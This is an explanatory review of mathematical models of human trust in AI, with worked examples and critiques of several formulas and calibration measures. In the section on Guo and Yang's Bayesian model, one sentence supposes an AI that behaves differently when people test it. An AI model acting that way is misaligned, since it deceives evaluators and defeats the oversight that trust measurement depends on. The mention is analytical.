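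However, the other equations often produce the wrong value of Tₚ for such an observer. Suppose an observer expects almost nothing of a useless system and sees almost nothing, say 0.01 for each. The ratio of B to φ is 1, and so is u, so Tₚ is 1. By the formula, this observer trusts the system completely, and T is 0.5. An observer who expected a lot and saw nothing has a Tₚ of zero and a T of 1. The observer who knew the system was useless therefore scores worse than the one who has just been disappointed. If both the expected and the observed behaviour are exactly zero, Tₚ is undefined because calculating it requires dividing zero by zero.

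The same problem arises whenever a system behaves exactly as expected. A commuter who expects a navigation app to be wrong nine times in ten, and finds that it is, has a Tₚ of 1. The victims of a system that did harm as reliably as they expected would also have a Tₚ of 1.

The problem probably comes from the word "expectation", which can mean either a prediction or a requirement. A patient may require an accurate diagnosis from a cheap app but predict a poor one. The ISO definition is most naturally read as describing requirements, and if φ is what the patient requires, a system that fully meets it should score high. But uncertainty reduction theory is about predictions. The formula uses φ for both, and the two match only when people predict that they will get what they require.

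The formula also gives odd results when a system exceeds expectations. If an observer expects 0.5 and sees 0.8, Tₚ is 1.19, although perceived trustworthiness should presumably not exceed 1. Expressing the same values as 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale lowers Tₚ to 0.08, so the choice of scale alone can change the result from more than complete trust to almost none.

Bisconti and colleagues want the formula to show trustworthiness rising as behaviour comes closer to expectations, but these problems can reverse that relationship, so that a weak system scores higher when it falls short of what its users expect. If a system with a Tᵢ of 0.2 behaves exactly as expected, Tₚ is 1 and T is 0.56. If the observer expected 1 and saw only 0.4, Tₚ falls to 0.22 and T rises to 0.98.

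Their prediction that transparency and oversight build trust has a similar problem. These features affect the formula only through expected behaviour, which is in the denominator of the equation for Tₚ. Suppose a doctor's supervision raises a patient's expectation of an AI system from 0.9 to 1, while observed behaviour stays at 0.8. Perceived trustworthiness then falls from 0.80 to 0.65. Oversight could still increase trust if it improved observed behaviour enough or lowered expectations, but without an equation for φ, nobody can tell which effect the formula predicts.

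### The size and direction of an error

The main equation does not show whether trust is too high or too low. T is 0.71 when an observer has a Tₚ of 0.8 for a system with a Tᵢ of 0.4, and it is also 0.71 when those two values are swapped. A designer who sees only T cannot tell which error to correct.

The range of scores is also misleading. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the gap between them is at most 1, so T cannot fall below 0.5. Complete trust in a system that has none of the qualities it needs therefore scores 0.5, which a reader could mistake for a middling result. The equation is also least sensitive when the gap is largest. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.1 lowers T from 1 to 0.91, but widening it from 0.9 to 1 lowers T only from 0.53 to 0.50. Subtracting the gap from 1 would be simpler and would spread the scores evenly from 0 to 1.

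Bisconti and colleagues call u perceived uncertainty, although it is highest when the observer is least uncertain; the name does not affect the calculation. They say they chose an exponential function because people tolerate small deviations much better than large ones. With γ at 1, however, the first 0.1 of mismatch lowers u by 0.095, while an increase from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by only 0.039, so small deviations have the largest effect for their size. Squaring the mismatch inside the exponential would better match the tolerance they describe, because u would then fall slowly at first.

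A more basic limitation is that u depends only on the mismatch between expected and observed behaviour, so it does not separately measure how sure the observer is. A veteran and a newcomer who expect and see the same behaviour get the same u. Other models avoid this by treating uncertainty as a variance, separate from the expectation.

### Scores for the hundred tasks

Applying the main equation to the hundred-task example requires using the success rate as the share of required qualities and the user's expectation as perceived trustworthiness. Both are 0.84 over all hundred tasks, so T is 1. The formula misses the user's errors for the same reason the average expectation error does.

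Scoring the two kinds of task separately reveals the errors but not their direction. The last column shows the results when Tₚ comes from the other equations, with γ = 1, φ = 0.84 and the assistant's success rate as the observed behaviour.

| Tasks | Assistant's success rate | User expects | T with the expectation as Tₚ | T with Tₚ calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
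| Routine | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Unusual | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The full calculation gives the unusual tasks a score of 0.91, although the user's expectation is 44 points too high, because Tₚ describes the user's attitude after seeing the assistant work. The user expected 0.84 and saw 0.40, which gives a Tₚ of 0.31, fairly close to the assistant's true rate. The score may describe that later attitude accurately, but it comes too late to warn anyone who has already handed over the tasks.

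The score of 0.86 for all hundred tasks is lower than the score for either kind separately. Over the whole day, the assistant does as well as the user expected, so Tₚ is 1, which counts as overtrust in the formula because the assistant deserves only 0.84. For this user, the full formula indicates a problem overall, where the expectation is right, and almost hides the problem on the unusual tasks. The simpler comparison in the fourth column is more useful, as long as someone knows to separate the two kinds of task.

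### Limits and a planned experiment

Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their formula. It is static, so it describes one moment and not how trust changes with experience. It covers one observer and one AI system, although a patient's trust in medical software may depend on trust in the hospital that installed it. People and cultures differ in which qualities they look for. The formula also does not represent the very different goals and concerns that a doctor and a patient can have about the same system. They concede, too, that the line between intrinsic and perceived qualities is debatable, because human developers choose which qualities to build in.

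They also say that the effects of transparency, agency locus and oversight on uncertainty still need testing. Aquilino and colleagues had already set out a design in the 2023 workshop paper. Participants would see 25%, 50% or 100% of the available information about a system. The researchers would tell them either that people had programmed it or that it used machine learning, and they would receive its output either directly or through a person. Each participant would experience only one of the twelve possible combinations.

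The researchers plan two studies. In one, participants, half of them AI experts and half laypeople, play patients who receive a diagnosis and a treatment plan from an AI system. In the other, current or former first responders use a system that advises them about a rescue. The researchers predict that a moderate amount of information will produce the most trust, because it reduces uncertainty without overloading the user. They also predict more trust when people programmed the system, when a person oversees it and when the user's own health is not at stake.

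Six questions measure uncertainty on a seven-point scale, including "How confident were you in predicting the system's judgments?" High answers mean low uncertainty, so higher scores correspond to higher values of u. Eight statements measure trust, and most are about whether the participant would feel comfortable depending on the system. One still mentions a "challenging legal problem", which doesn't fit studies of medicine and rescue.

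The experiment could show whether the three features affect trust by reducing uncertainty. To test the formula, the researchers would also need to measure expected behaviour, observed behaviour and the system's intrinsic qualities. They could then compare participants' stated confidence with the u that the equation predicts and estimate γ from the data. No test of the formula appears to have been published.

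### Which questionnaires could supply the inputs

The 2025 review by Aquilino and colleagues gives some idea of how hard such a test would be. They searched three databases for articles published before December 2023, found 1,283 records, and kept 45 studies that measured trust in AI with multi-item questionnaires. All but two measured what the review calls cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of qualities such as competence and reliability. Twenty-four measured affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond and involves qualities such as honesty and benevolence.

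Perceived trustworthiness is the easiest input to find. The review identifies three studies that measured trustworthiness instead of trust, covering AI in government decisions, a system for selecting job candidates, and recommendations to police officers. All three asked about competence or ability and about honesty or integrity. The answers could serve directly as Tₚ, which would avoid the troublesome ratio of observed to expected behaviour. However, a researcher would still have to justify comparing an average questionnaire rating with a share of technical qualities.

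Expected behaviour is harder to measure. Two of the studies measured "performance expectancy", roughly a person's belief that a system will help them do something better. This is close to φ, but it concerns the system's usefulness in general, not what it will do on a given task. A researcher would also need to ask participants what they expect before they see the system work, because people who have just watched it fail may misremember what they expected.

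The review names Liu's experiment as the only study of uncertainty, but its own tables include another that measured "information uncertainty", using software that suggests which computer files to delete. Several studies measured propensity to trust or personality, so M is better covered than u.

User questionnaires cannot measure intrinsic trustworthiness, because somebody has to examine the system itself. Most of the studies would not have allowed such an examination. Nine asked about AI in general, nine used written scenarios with no real behaviour to observe, and fourteen asked people to remember systems they had used. Only thirteen had participants complete a task with an AI system. These are the most promising designs for a test, because the researchers could measure what the system did and ask participants about the same behaviour.

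### The formula in NIST's draft

An earlier proposal dealt with the importance of different qualities and with risk, both of which are missing from the 2024 formula. Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggested an equation for how much a user trusts an AI system:

Trust = UTP × UX × PTT

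UTP, or user trust potential, covers the user's personality, culture, age and experience, much as M does for Bisconti and colleagues. UX is the user's experience of the system, mainly how usable it is. PTT is perceived technical trustworthiness, which adds up the contributions of nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. The contribution of each one is:

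(importance to the user / total importance of all nine) × (measured value / risk)

Stanton and Jensen illustrate this with a doctor who uses a diagnostic system in critical care and a student who uses a music recommender. Both systems are 90% accurate, and both users rate the importance of accuracy at 9 out of 10. The doctor's ratings for all nine characteristics add up to 65, so accuracy has a weight of 9/65, or 0.138. (The draft gives 0.1238, which is an arithmetic error.) The risk is 10 out of 10, and dividing the 90% accuracy by the risk gives 0.09, so accuracy contributes 0.138 × 0.09, or about 0.012. The student's ratings add up to 44 and the risk is 2, so accuracy contributes 0.205 × 0.45, or about 0.092.

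Adding up all nine characteristics from the draft's figures gives a PTT of about 0.07 for the diagnostic system and 0.29 for the music recommender. The recommender scores about four times as high because its risk is lower, even though it is the weaker system by its user's own priorities, with a weighted average of 58% against 74%. People reasonably demand more of a system when mistakes are dangerous, but dividing by risk is a crude way to represent this, since even a flawless system cannot score above 0.1 at a risk of 10.

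Stanton and Jensen call the equation illustrative, and NIST also presented it as a way to show how various factors contribute to trust. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023. Unlike the formula from Bisconti and colleagues, the equation estimates only how much somebody trusts a system, not how much trust the system deserves. Using PTT as the perceived trustworthiness in the 2024 formula would supply that comparison, along with weights and an allowance for risk. But the ceiling of 0.1 would still apply, so a good diagnostic system in critical care would appear badly undertrusted whatever the doctor thought of it.

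## Trust as an estimate that carries its own uncertainty

The formula from Bisconti and colleagues does not distinguish a veteran user from a newcomer if both expect an 84% success rate. Statisticians represent the difference in certainty by pairing each estimate with a measure of its uncertainty, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Several models of trust do the same.

### Counting successes and failures

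The usual tool is the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. Someone who starts out thinking every rate equally likely begins with 1 for each, then adds 1 to α after a success and 1 to β after a failure. The mean of the curve is the expected success rate, and its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) measures the doubt about that rate:

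mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)]

After 8 successes and 2 failures, α is 9 and β is 3, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.12. After 84 successes and 16 failures, the mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.04. Three more failures in a row would lower the first mean from 0.75 to 0.60, but the second only from 0.83 to 0.81.

The longer record, from the assistant in the hundred-task example, gives a user too much confidence about the unusual tasks. Counting all hundred results only lowers the user's expectation from 84% to 83%, so the 44-point error on those tasks hardly shrinks. Meanwhile, the user's uncertainty has fallen by two thirds since the tenth task. The true rate of 40% on the unusual tasks is now almost twelve standard deviations below the mean, so the user would consider it practically impossible. The calculation correctly estimates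 the overall rate, but it treats all tasks as alike.

Counting routine and unusual tasks separately solves the problem. The estimate for routine tasks then has a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the estimate for unusual tasks has a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The user is rightly less sure about the unusual tasks, having seen only twenty. But, as with the earlier measures, somebody has to know to divide the tasks first.

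### Fitting the counts to people's ratings

People may not give a success and a failure the same weight. The Bayesian model in Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* therefore adds one amount to α after a success and a different amount to β after a failure. The model's four parameters for each person are the starting values of α and β and these two amounts. The predicted trust rating is the mean of the beta distribution.

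Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. Participants could see only one of the two tasks at a time, so they had reason to rely on the drones' automatic threat alerts, which were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang learned typical parameter values from the other 38 people, then adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards.

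Guo and Yang's model had a root-mean-square error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo, another probabilistic model. However, Guo and Yang had modified the other two models to use only the drones' performance, so OPTIMo ran without the data on people's behaviour that it normally uses. They suggest that their model did better partly because a failure changes its prediction a lot at first and less later on, a pattern that isn't built into the other two. Their model needs occasional ratings to stay accurate, and its error rose to 0.085 when it received one every 25 trials.

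The model fitted most participants well. Some participants, called "oscillators", had trust that kept swinging, and a few "disbelievers" reported almost no trust whatever the drones did.

For most people the gain from a failure was larger than the gain from a success, and this has an awkward consequence. If the system's success rate is r and the gains are wˢ and wᶠ, trust settles in the long run at:

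r wˢ / [r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ]

This equals r only if the gains are equal. With gains of 20 and 50, which Guo and Yang use in an illustration, trust in an assistant that is right 84% of the time settles at 68%. The curve around that figure keeps narrowing, so in this model a user with more experience becomes more certain of an estimate that is 16 points too low. The user in the hundred-task example scores 70% alone, so with trust at 68%, such a user would end up doing every task by hand.

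The width of the curve also may not measure anyone's uncertainty. Guo and Yang fitted the curve to trust ratings, so its width describes how far a rating is likely to fall from the prediction. Someone who answers "about 70%, but I'm guessing" after every trial would have a narrow curve. Participants also rated their confidence, but the model does not use those ratings.

*TIP* (2023) extends the approach to teams, where people also hear about a robot from one another. If a person trusts the robot less than a teammate does, the person's α rises in proportion to the difference and to their trust in the teammate.

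Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes an AI's ability stays constant and that people can immediately see whether its results are right. The first assumption fails if an update changes the AI, or if the AI behaves differently when people test it.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* introduced subjective logic, a notation that most people would find easier to read than a standard deviation of 0.04. It represents a view of a statement, such as "the assistant will get this right", as an "opinion" with three parts that add up to 1. Belief (b) is the weight for the statement, disbelief (d) is the weight against it, and uncertainty (u) is the weight that the evidence leaves unassigned. A fourth number, the base rate (a), is the probability a person would assign without any evidence. The expected probability is b + a × u.

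Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, gives the exact conversion from a record of r successes and s failures:

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

His example is an urn with unknown numbers of red and black balls. After drawing seven red balls and one black, an observer has a belief of 0.7 that the next will be red, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With a base rate of one half, the expected probability of drawing red next is 0.8.

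For the assistant, also with a base rate of one half, the two notations compare as follows:

| Record | Expected rate | Standard deviation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 2 wrong | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| All tasks: 84 right, 16 wrong | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Routine: 76 right, 4 wrong | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Unusual: 8 right, 12 wrong | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

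The conversion works in both directions, so an opinion contains the same information as a beta distribution and likewise fails to account for unusual tasks. But u isolates the lack of evidence better than the standard deviation. It is 0.02 after any hundred tasks, whether the assistant got 50 right or 98. The standard deviation is 0.05 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, because it also depends on how mixed the results are.

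The base rate represents a person's starting attitude. After the first ten tasks, an optimist with a base rate of 0.9 would expect 82%, and a pessimist with a base rate of 0.1 would expect 68%. After all hundred, the optimist would expect 84% and the pessimist 83%. In the model from Akash and colleagues, by contrast, a person's initial expectation never loses its influence.

Subjective logic also has a rule for second-hand opinions, which *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes. The listener multiplies the speaker's belief and disbelief by the listener's belief in the speaker, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. If a reviewer's opinion of an assistant is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, a reader whose belief in the reviewer is 0.6 ends up with 0.48 belief, 0.06 disbelief and 0.46 uncertainty. The rule makes sense for a careless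 reviewer, whose opinion is worth less, but it wastes information when a reviewer is reliably wrong, since the reader could learn a good deal by believing the opposite.

Researchers still use the notation. *PaTAS* (2025) applies it to trust in neural networks, and *CRiDiT* (2026) to human trust, where r and s are the numbers of recommendations a user accepts and rejects. These counts measure the user's reliance, which may differ from their expectations.

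### Beliefs about what kind of system it is

Counting treats a system as a source of successes and failures, with no account of why they occur. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, begin instead with what the system might be. In their framework, a person has several possible models of an AI agent in mind, each describing what it can do and what it is trying to achieve, and gives each a probability. The person also has an idea of how the task should ideally go. From this comes a "contract", a standard that the agent's behaviour should meet. Trust rises with the probability that the agent will meet it:

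P(contract) = Σ P(contract | model) × P(model)

The user in the hundred-task example might have two models of the assistant in mind. A generalist gets 84% of every kind of task right, while a specialist gets 95% of routine tasks and 40% of unusual ones right. If the user thinks the generalist is 80% likely, the chance of success on an unusual task is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.40, or about 75%. Suppose the assistant then fails on an unusual task. A specialist fails on 60% of these and a generalist on 16%, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the assistant is a specialist rises from 20% to about 48%.

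| | Probability of specialist | Expected on unusual tasks | Expected on routine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 75% | 86% |
| After one failure on an unusual task | 48% | 63% | 89% |
| After two | 78% | 50% | 93% |

The failures *raise* this user's expectation for routine tasks because they are evidence that the assistant is a specialist. A single beta distribution could not produce this result. Neither could two separate counts, since a failure on one kind of task would leave the other count unchanged. The user learns so quickly only because they already considered it possible that the assistant was a specialist. Someone who had considered only generalists would attribute the failures to bad luck or to an assistant that is worse at everything.

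Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when the probability a person assigns to the agent meeting the contract equals the actual probability. Because this definition compares two probabilities of the same event, it avoids the scale problem in Bisconti and colleagues' formula. The contract still has to specify the kind of task, since an expectation of 84% is appropriate for the hundred tasks as a whole but not for the unusual ones.

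The framework also has a condition for relying on the agent. With U₊ for the value of a success, U₋ for the (negative) value of a failure and C for the cost of turning the agent's decision down, the person should accept it if:

P(contract) × U₊ + [1 − P(contract)] × U₋ > −C

If a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 40, a user who is right 70% of the time alone can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40, or −5 points. Turning the assistant down thus loses 5 points on average, and the condition holds when the assistant's expected success rate is above 70%. At the start, the user in the table hands over both routine and unusual tasks. After a single failure on an unusual task, they do the unusual tasks themselves and continue to hand over the routine ones, which is the best arrangement.

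This condition does not account for how uncertain a person is about their estimate. Someone who thinks a robot is equally likely to be perfect or useless gives it the same 50% chance of success as someone who is sure that it succeeds half the time. Both should make the same choice, but they would learn different things from watching the robot once.

Zahedi and colleagues created the first of these states of mind in an online experiment with 123 people. Participants played employees who had to advise their company on buying a robot. In one scenario, they learned that the robot had a 50% chance of being able to lift heavy blocks, then watched a video in which it either lifted one or failed. A questionnaire before and after the video measured trust, with separate scores for performance, process and purpose. As the framework predicts, trust rose after the success and fell after the failure, and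 the performance score changed most.

The other two scenarios gave weaker support. In one, the robot had to put a purple block in a bowl by the easiest route. Some participants saw it ignore an accessible block and dig out another from under two red ones. Their trust rose when it should have fallen, apparently because the robot still got the block into the bowl. The rise was statistically significant for every score except the process score. In the last scenario, the robot was supposed to help the participant's friend win a stacking contest. When it helped the friend's rival instead, trust fell, but not significantly.

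With only 18 to 22 people in each condition, the study could have missed modest effects. It also tested only the direction in which trust changed. Zahedi and colleagues did not ask participants how likely they thought each kind of robot was, so the results cannot show whether trust follows the equation. The contract is also flexible enough to explain the purple block result afterwards, because rising trust fits the framework if participants merely wanted the block in the bowl. A stricter test would ask people for their contract before showing them the video.

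### Trust as precision

Trust can also mean the weight a person gives to what a source tells them. In statistics, the natural weight is precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the source's errors. For example, a driver thinks a trip will take 40 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, while a navigation app predicts 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5. The precisions are 0.01 and 0.04, so the app's prediction gets four times the weight of the driver's, and the combined estimate is 32 minutes.

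A driver who trusts the app less can discount the precision it reports. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which models how people and language models learn from each other, represents partial trust as a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reported precision. A factor of one half would move the driver's estimate to 33.3 minutes.

*Trust as Predictive Precision*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes treating trust as the precision that one agent learns to assign to another's messages. The agents exchange noisy messages about the world, and each learns this precision by minimising log loss, a penalty that is heaviest for confident predictions that turn out wrong. The learned precision allows for both noise in the source and mismatch between the ways the two agents represent the world.

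In the simplest case, where errors follow a normal distribution, minimising log loss sets the precision to 1 divided by the average squared error. If the app's map makes every trip estimate 3 minutes too short and traffic adds random errors with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the average squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, and the precision is 0.04. A driver who learns to add the missing 3 minutes can raise the precision to 0.0625, because only the traffic errors remain.

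The paper concludes that agreement supports trust only through calibrated predictive reliability. For example, two apps that use the same faulty map will always agree, but their agreement is no reason to believe either. The definition also lets one check precision, unlike a trust rating from 1 to 10, by comparing the weight a person gives a source with the weight its errors justify.

*Trust as Extended Control* (2021) uses active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which one inference process governs both what an agent believes and what it does. The paper suggests checking which kinds of precision match validated measures of trust. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, use the same framework to give an agent a separate level of confidence for each partner.

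Their simulated agent plays an investment game with four partners. In each round it has 10 points and stakes up to 5 of them on one partner. If the partner cooperates, the agent finishes with 10 points plus half its stake. If not, it loses the stake. Before the partner responds, the agent has assigned a probability to each response. If p is the probability it gave to what the partner then did, the evidence about its model of that partner is:

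φ = α log(p / 0.5)

α sets how strongly the agent reacts. With α at 1, a response the agent thought 90% likely gives evidence of +0.59 and one it thought 10% likely gives −1.61, so one big surprise outweighs two good predictions. Positive evidence raises the agent's precision for that partner, which makes the agent commit more firmly to whichever plan looks best, but it does not directly change what the agent believes about the partner.

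Over 30 simulated runs, precision had a correlation of −0.660 with how surprising the partner's responses were and only 0.094 with how much the agent earned. The first correlation is expected because surprise drives the update, but it confirms that the link holds when the agent also chooses its partners. When Shah and Pashea pooled the evidence from all four partners into one level of confidence, the correlation with surprise weakened to −0.454. Pooling partners resembles pooling routine and unusual tasks, although here the agent still held separate beliefs about each partner.

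Greater confidence made the agent more decisive. The agent earned about 2,003 points, compared with 1,967 for a version that tracked confidence but did not act on it, though the difference could be due to chance.

In another test, one partner turned hostile at round 31. The agent could keep acting on confidence it had built up before the change. It still earned 58 points more than an agent with no such mechanism, so the lag did not cancel the benefit of being decisive in this game. This type of partner cooperates 70% of the time when trusting and 10% when hostile, so it is easier to predict after the betrayal, and the agent's precision should rise once its beliefs catch up. High precision here means that the agent can predict what a partner will do, whether or not it expects the partner to help.

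These results all come from simulations with scripted partners. It is still unknown whether people's confidence in an AI system follows predictability in the same way.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

A researcher who treats trust as a weight cannot always infer how good a person thinks an AI is from how far its advice moves that person. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that this inference fails when the AI reports calibrated probabilities.

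Suppose both answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely. The user's own evidence makes "yes" 60% likely, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI, using different evidence, reports 90%, or 9 to 1. A Bayesian multiplies the odds and gets 13.5 to 1, or 93%. A user who thinks the AI is brilliant and one who thinks it is mediocre both arrive at 93%, as long as both believe that its 90% reports come true 90% of the time. They disagree only about how often the AI will be able to report 90% instead of something closer to 50%.

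The algebra is short. Let x be the AI's report in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and let τ be the capability that the user attributes to it. In the model, x follows a normal distribution with variance 2τ, and its mean is τ if the answer is "yes" and −τ if it is "no". The weight of the report as evidence for "yes" is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

[(x + τ)² − (x − τ)²] / 4τ = 4xτ / 4τ = x

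The perceived capability τ cancels, so no amount of data on how the user responds to such reports can reveal it. A researcher could still learn something about τ from a choice the user makes *before* seeing the report, such as how much they would pay for it, because a more capable AI is more likely to give a decisive report.

The problem also disappears if the AI gives a bare answer. A Bayesian who hears only "yes" must supply the probability from their own view of the AI. If they think it is right 84% of the time, they treat its answer as odds of 5.25 to 1, and if they think 60%, as 1.5 to 1. So an AI that reports well-calibrated probabilities is more useful to the user but makes the user's trust harder to measure.

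Kong and colleagues respond by defining trust as a discount on the AI's log-odds, and they make no claim about the belief behind it. A value of 1 means the user takes the AI's report at face value. They estimated the discount from ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two models from 2024. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help, yet the estimated value was only 0.285. At that value, a user treats a 90% report as about 65%.

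This apparent severe undertrust could reflect what participants were shown. They saw the AI's response to the question, but not the 90% probability. Kong and colleagues calculated that probability from how often the AI got the question right over up to 50 attempts, and assumed that the response conveyed it in full. Participants who could not tell which questions were easy for the AI would give its answers similar weight on easy and hard questions, and this would appear in the estimate as a lack of trust.

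They also simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's by estimating which was more likely to be right. It improved accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o, but with Llama it was 1.4 points less accurate than the real participants, probably because people could read the weaker model's reasoning and notice when it was poor.

Giving the AI less than full weight is sometimes better. If the user already knows most of the AI's evidence but treats it as new, they count it twice, and discounting the AI reduces the resulting error. In the model, once more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the user's, this double counting means that advice from a weak enough AI lowers the user's accuracy, even at a discount value of 1. The estimated overlap in ChatBench was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double counting was probably a minor problem there.

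A discount can reflect an underlying belief. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) describe a person who reasons as a Bayesian but is unsure how their signals are generated, and they identify behaviour that reveals this doubt. Suppose half of all machines are faulty, and a warning light comes on in 80% of faulty machines and 20% of sound ones. Someone who fully trusts this description should conclude from the light that there is an 80% chance of a fault. If an engineer makes the light ten times rarer, so that it comes on in 8% of faulty machines and 2% of sound ones, the ratio is still 4 to 1 and the conclusion should be the same. A person who draws a different conclusion after the change therefore does not fully trust the description.

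A doubter might think there is a 10% chance that the light has faulty wiring and comes on half the time regardless. This person's estimate is 77% for the common light but only 64% for the rare one, because faulty wiring is a more likely explanation when the light should rarely come on. An experimenter could detect such doubts from behaviour alone by varying how rare a signal is. The same method could show whether a user takes an AI's probabilities at face value, but it would not recover the user's view of the AI's general ability, because that view cancels out for anyone who takes the probabilities at face value.

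## The gap between what language models know and what users think they know

Chatbots usually answer without giving a probability that the answer is right, so users have to judge that probability from how the answer reads. The language model behind a chatbot does calculate probabilities, for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that these internal probabilities were much better than users' own estimates at distinguishing a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The work was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

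Steyvers and colleagues use "model confidence" for the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct, and "human confidence" for the user's estimate of that probability. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the two match the model's actual accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Expected calibration error and AUC

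Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. A researcher sorts answers into bins by the confidence someone gave them, such as 80% to 90%. In each bin, the researcher takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, ignoring its direction. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

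Suppose a user judges ten answers. The user is 90% confident in each of six answers, of which three are right, and 60% confident in each of the other four, of which three are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 40 points in the first group and 15 points in the second, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30. The user's average confidence is 78% and the overall accuracy is 60%. These differ by only 18 points because the user's underconfidence in the second group offsets some of the overconfidence in the first.

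The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer received the higher confidence. If a user gives 90%, 80% and 60% to three right answers and 70% and 50% to two wrong ones, there are six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in all but one (60% against 70%), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving all five would not change it.

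AUC calculations normally count ties in confidence as half. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts them as zero, so anyone who reports the same confidence every time would get an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5, the score for guessing.

The user in the hundred-task example is such a person. All hundred expectations of 84% fall into one bin, in which the assistant is right 84% of the time, so ECE is 0. The 84 successes and 16 failures form 1,344 pairs, all of them ties, so the AUC is 0.5. ECE hides this user's problem, and AUC reveals it. Other users of the same assistant would score as follows:

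| User expects | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 84% on every task | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% on routine tasks, 40% on unusual ones | 0 | 0.83 |
| 75% on routine tasks, 20% on unusual ones | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 86% on routine tasks, 82% on unusual ones | 0.01 or 0.16 | 0.83 |

Even the user who knows both success rates exactly has an AUC below 1, because the assistant fails on four routine tasks and succeeds on eight unusual ones, and the user cannot tell which tasks these are.

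The last row shows a weakness in each score. With bins ten points wide, 86% and 82% fall in the same bin, so the errors on the two kinds of task nearly cancel and ECE is 0.01. With bins five points wide, they fall in different bins and ECE is 0.16. AUC gives full credit for a difference of four points when the real difference is 55. It is therefore not quite the same as Lee and See's resolution, which depends on how much trust changes as well as whether it changes in the right direction.

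### Users' estimates against the models' probabilities

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States. In the first experiment, 122 of them read explanations that language models had written in their usual style. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls GPT-4o) answered trivia questions.

For multiple-choice questions, model confidence was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, rescaled so that the probabilities of A, B, C and D added up to 1. For trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants never saw these figures. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They were judging answers they could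 already see, which is different from predicting how the model would do on questions not yet asked.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, users | AUC, model | AUC, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.592 |

An AUC of 0.59 means that a participant who read one right answer and one wrong one would rate the right one higher about 59% of the time, counting ties as half, which is only slightly better than chance. Participants who thought they knew a subject well did not do noticeably better. With GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and their calibration error was almost the same.

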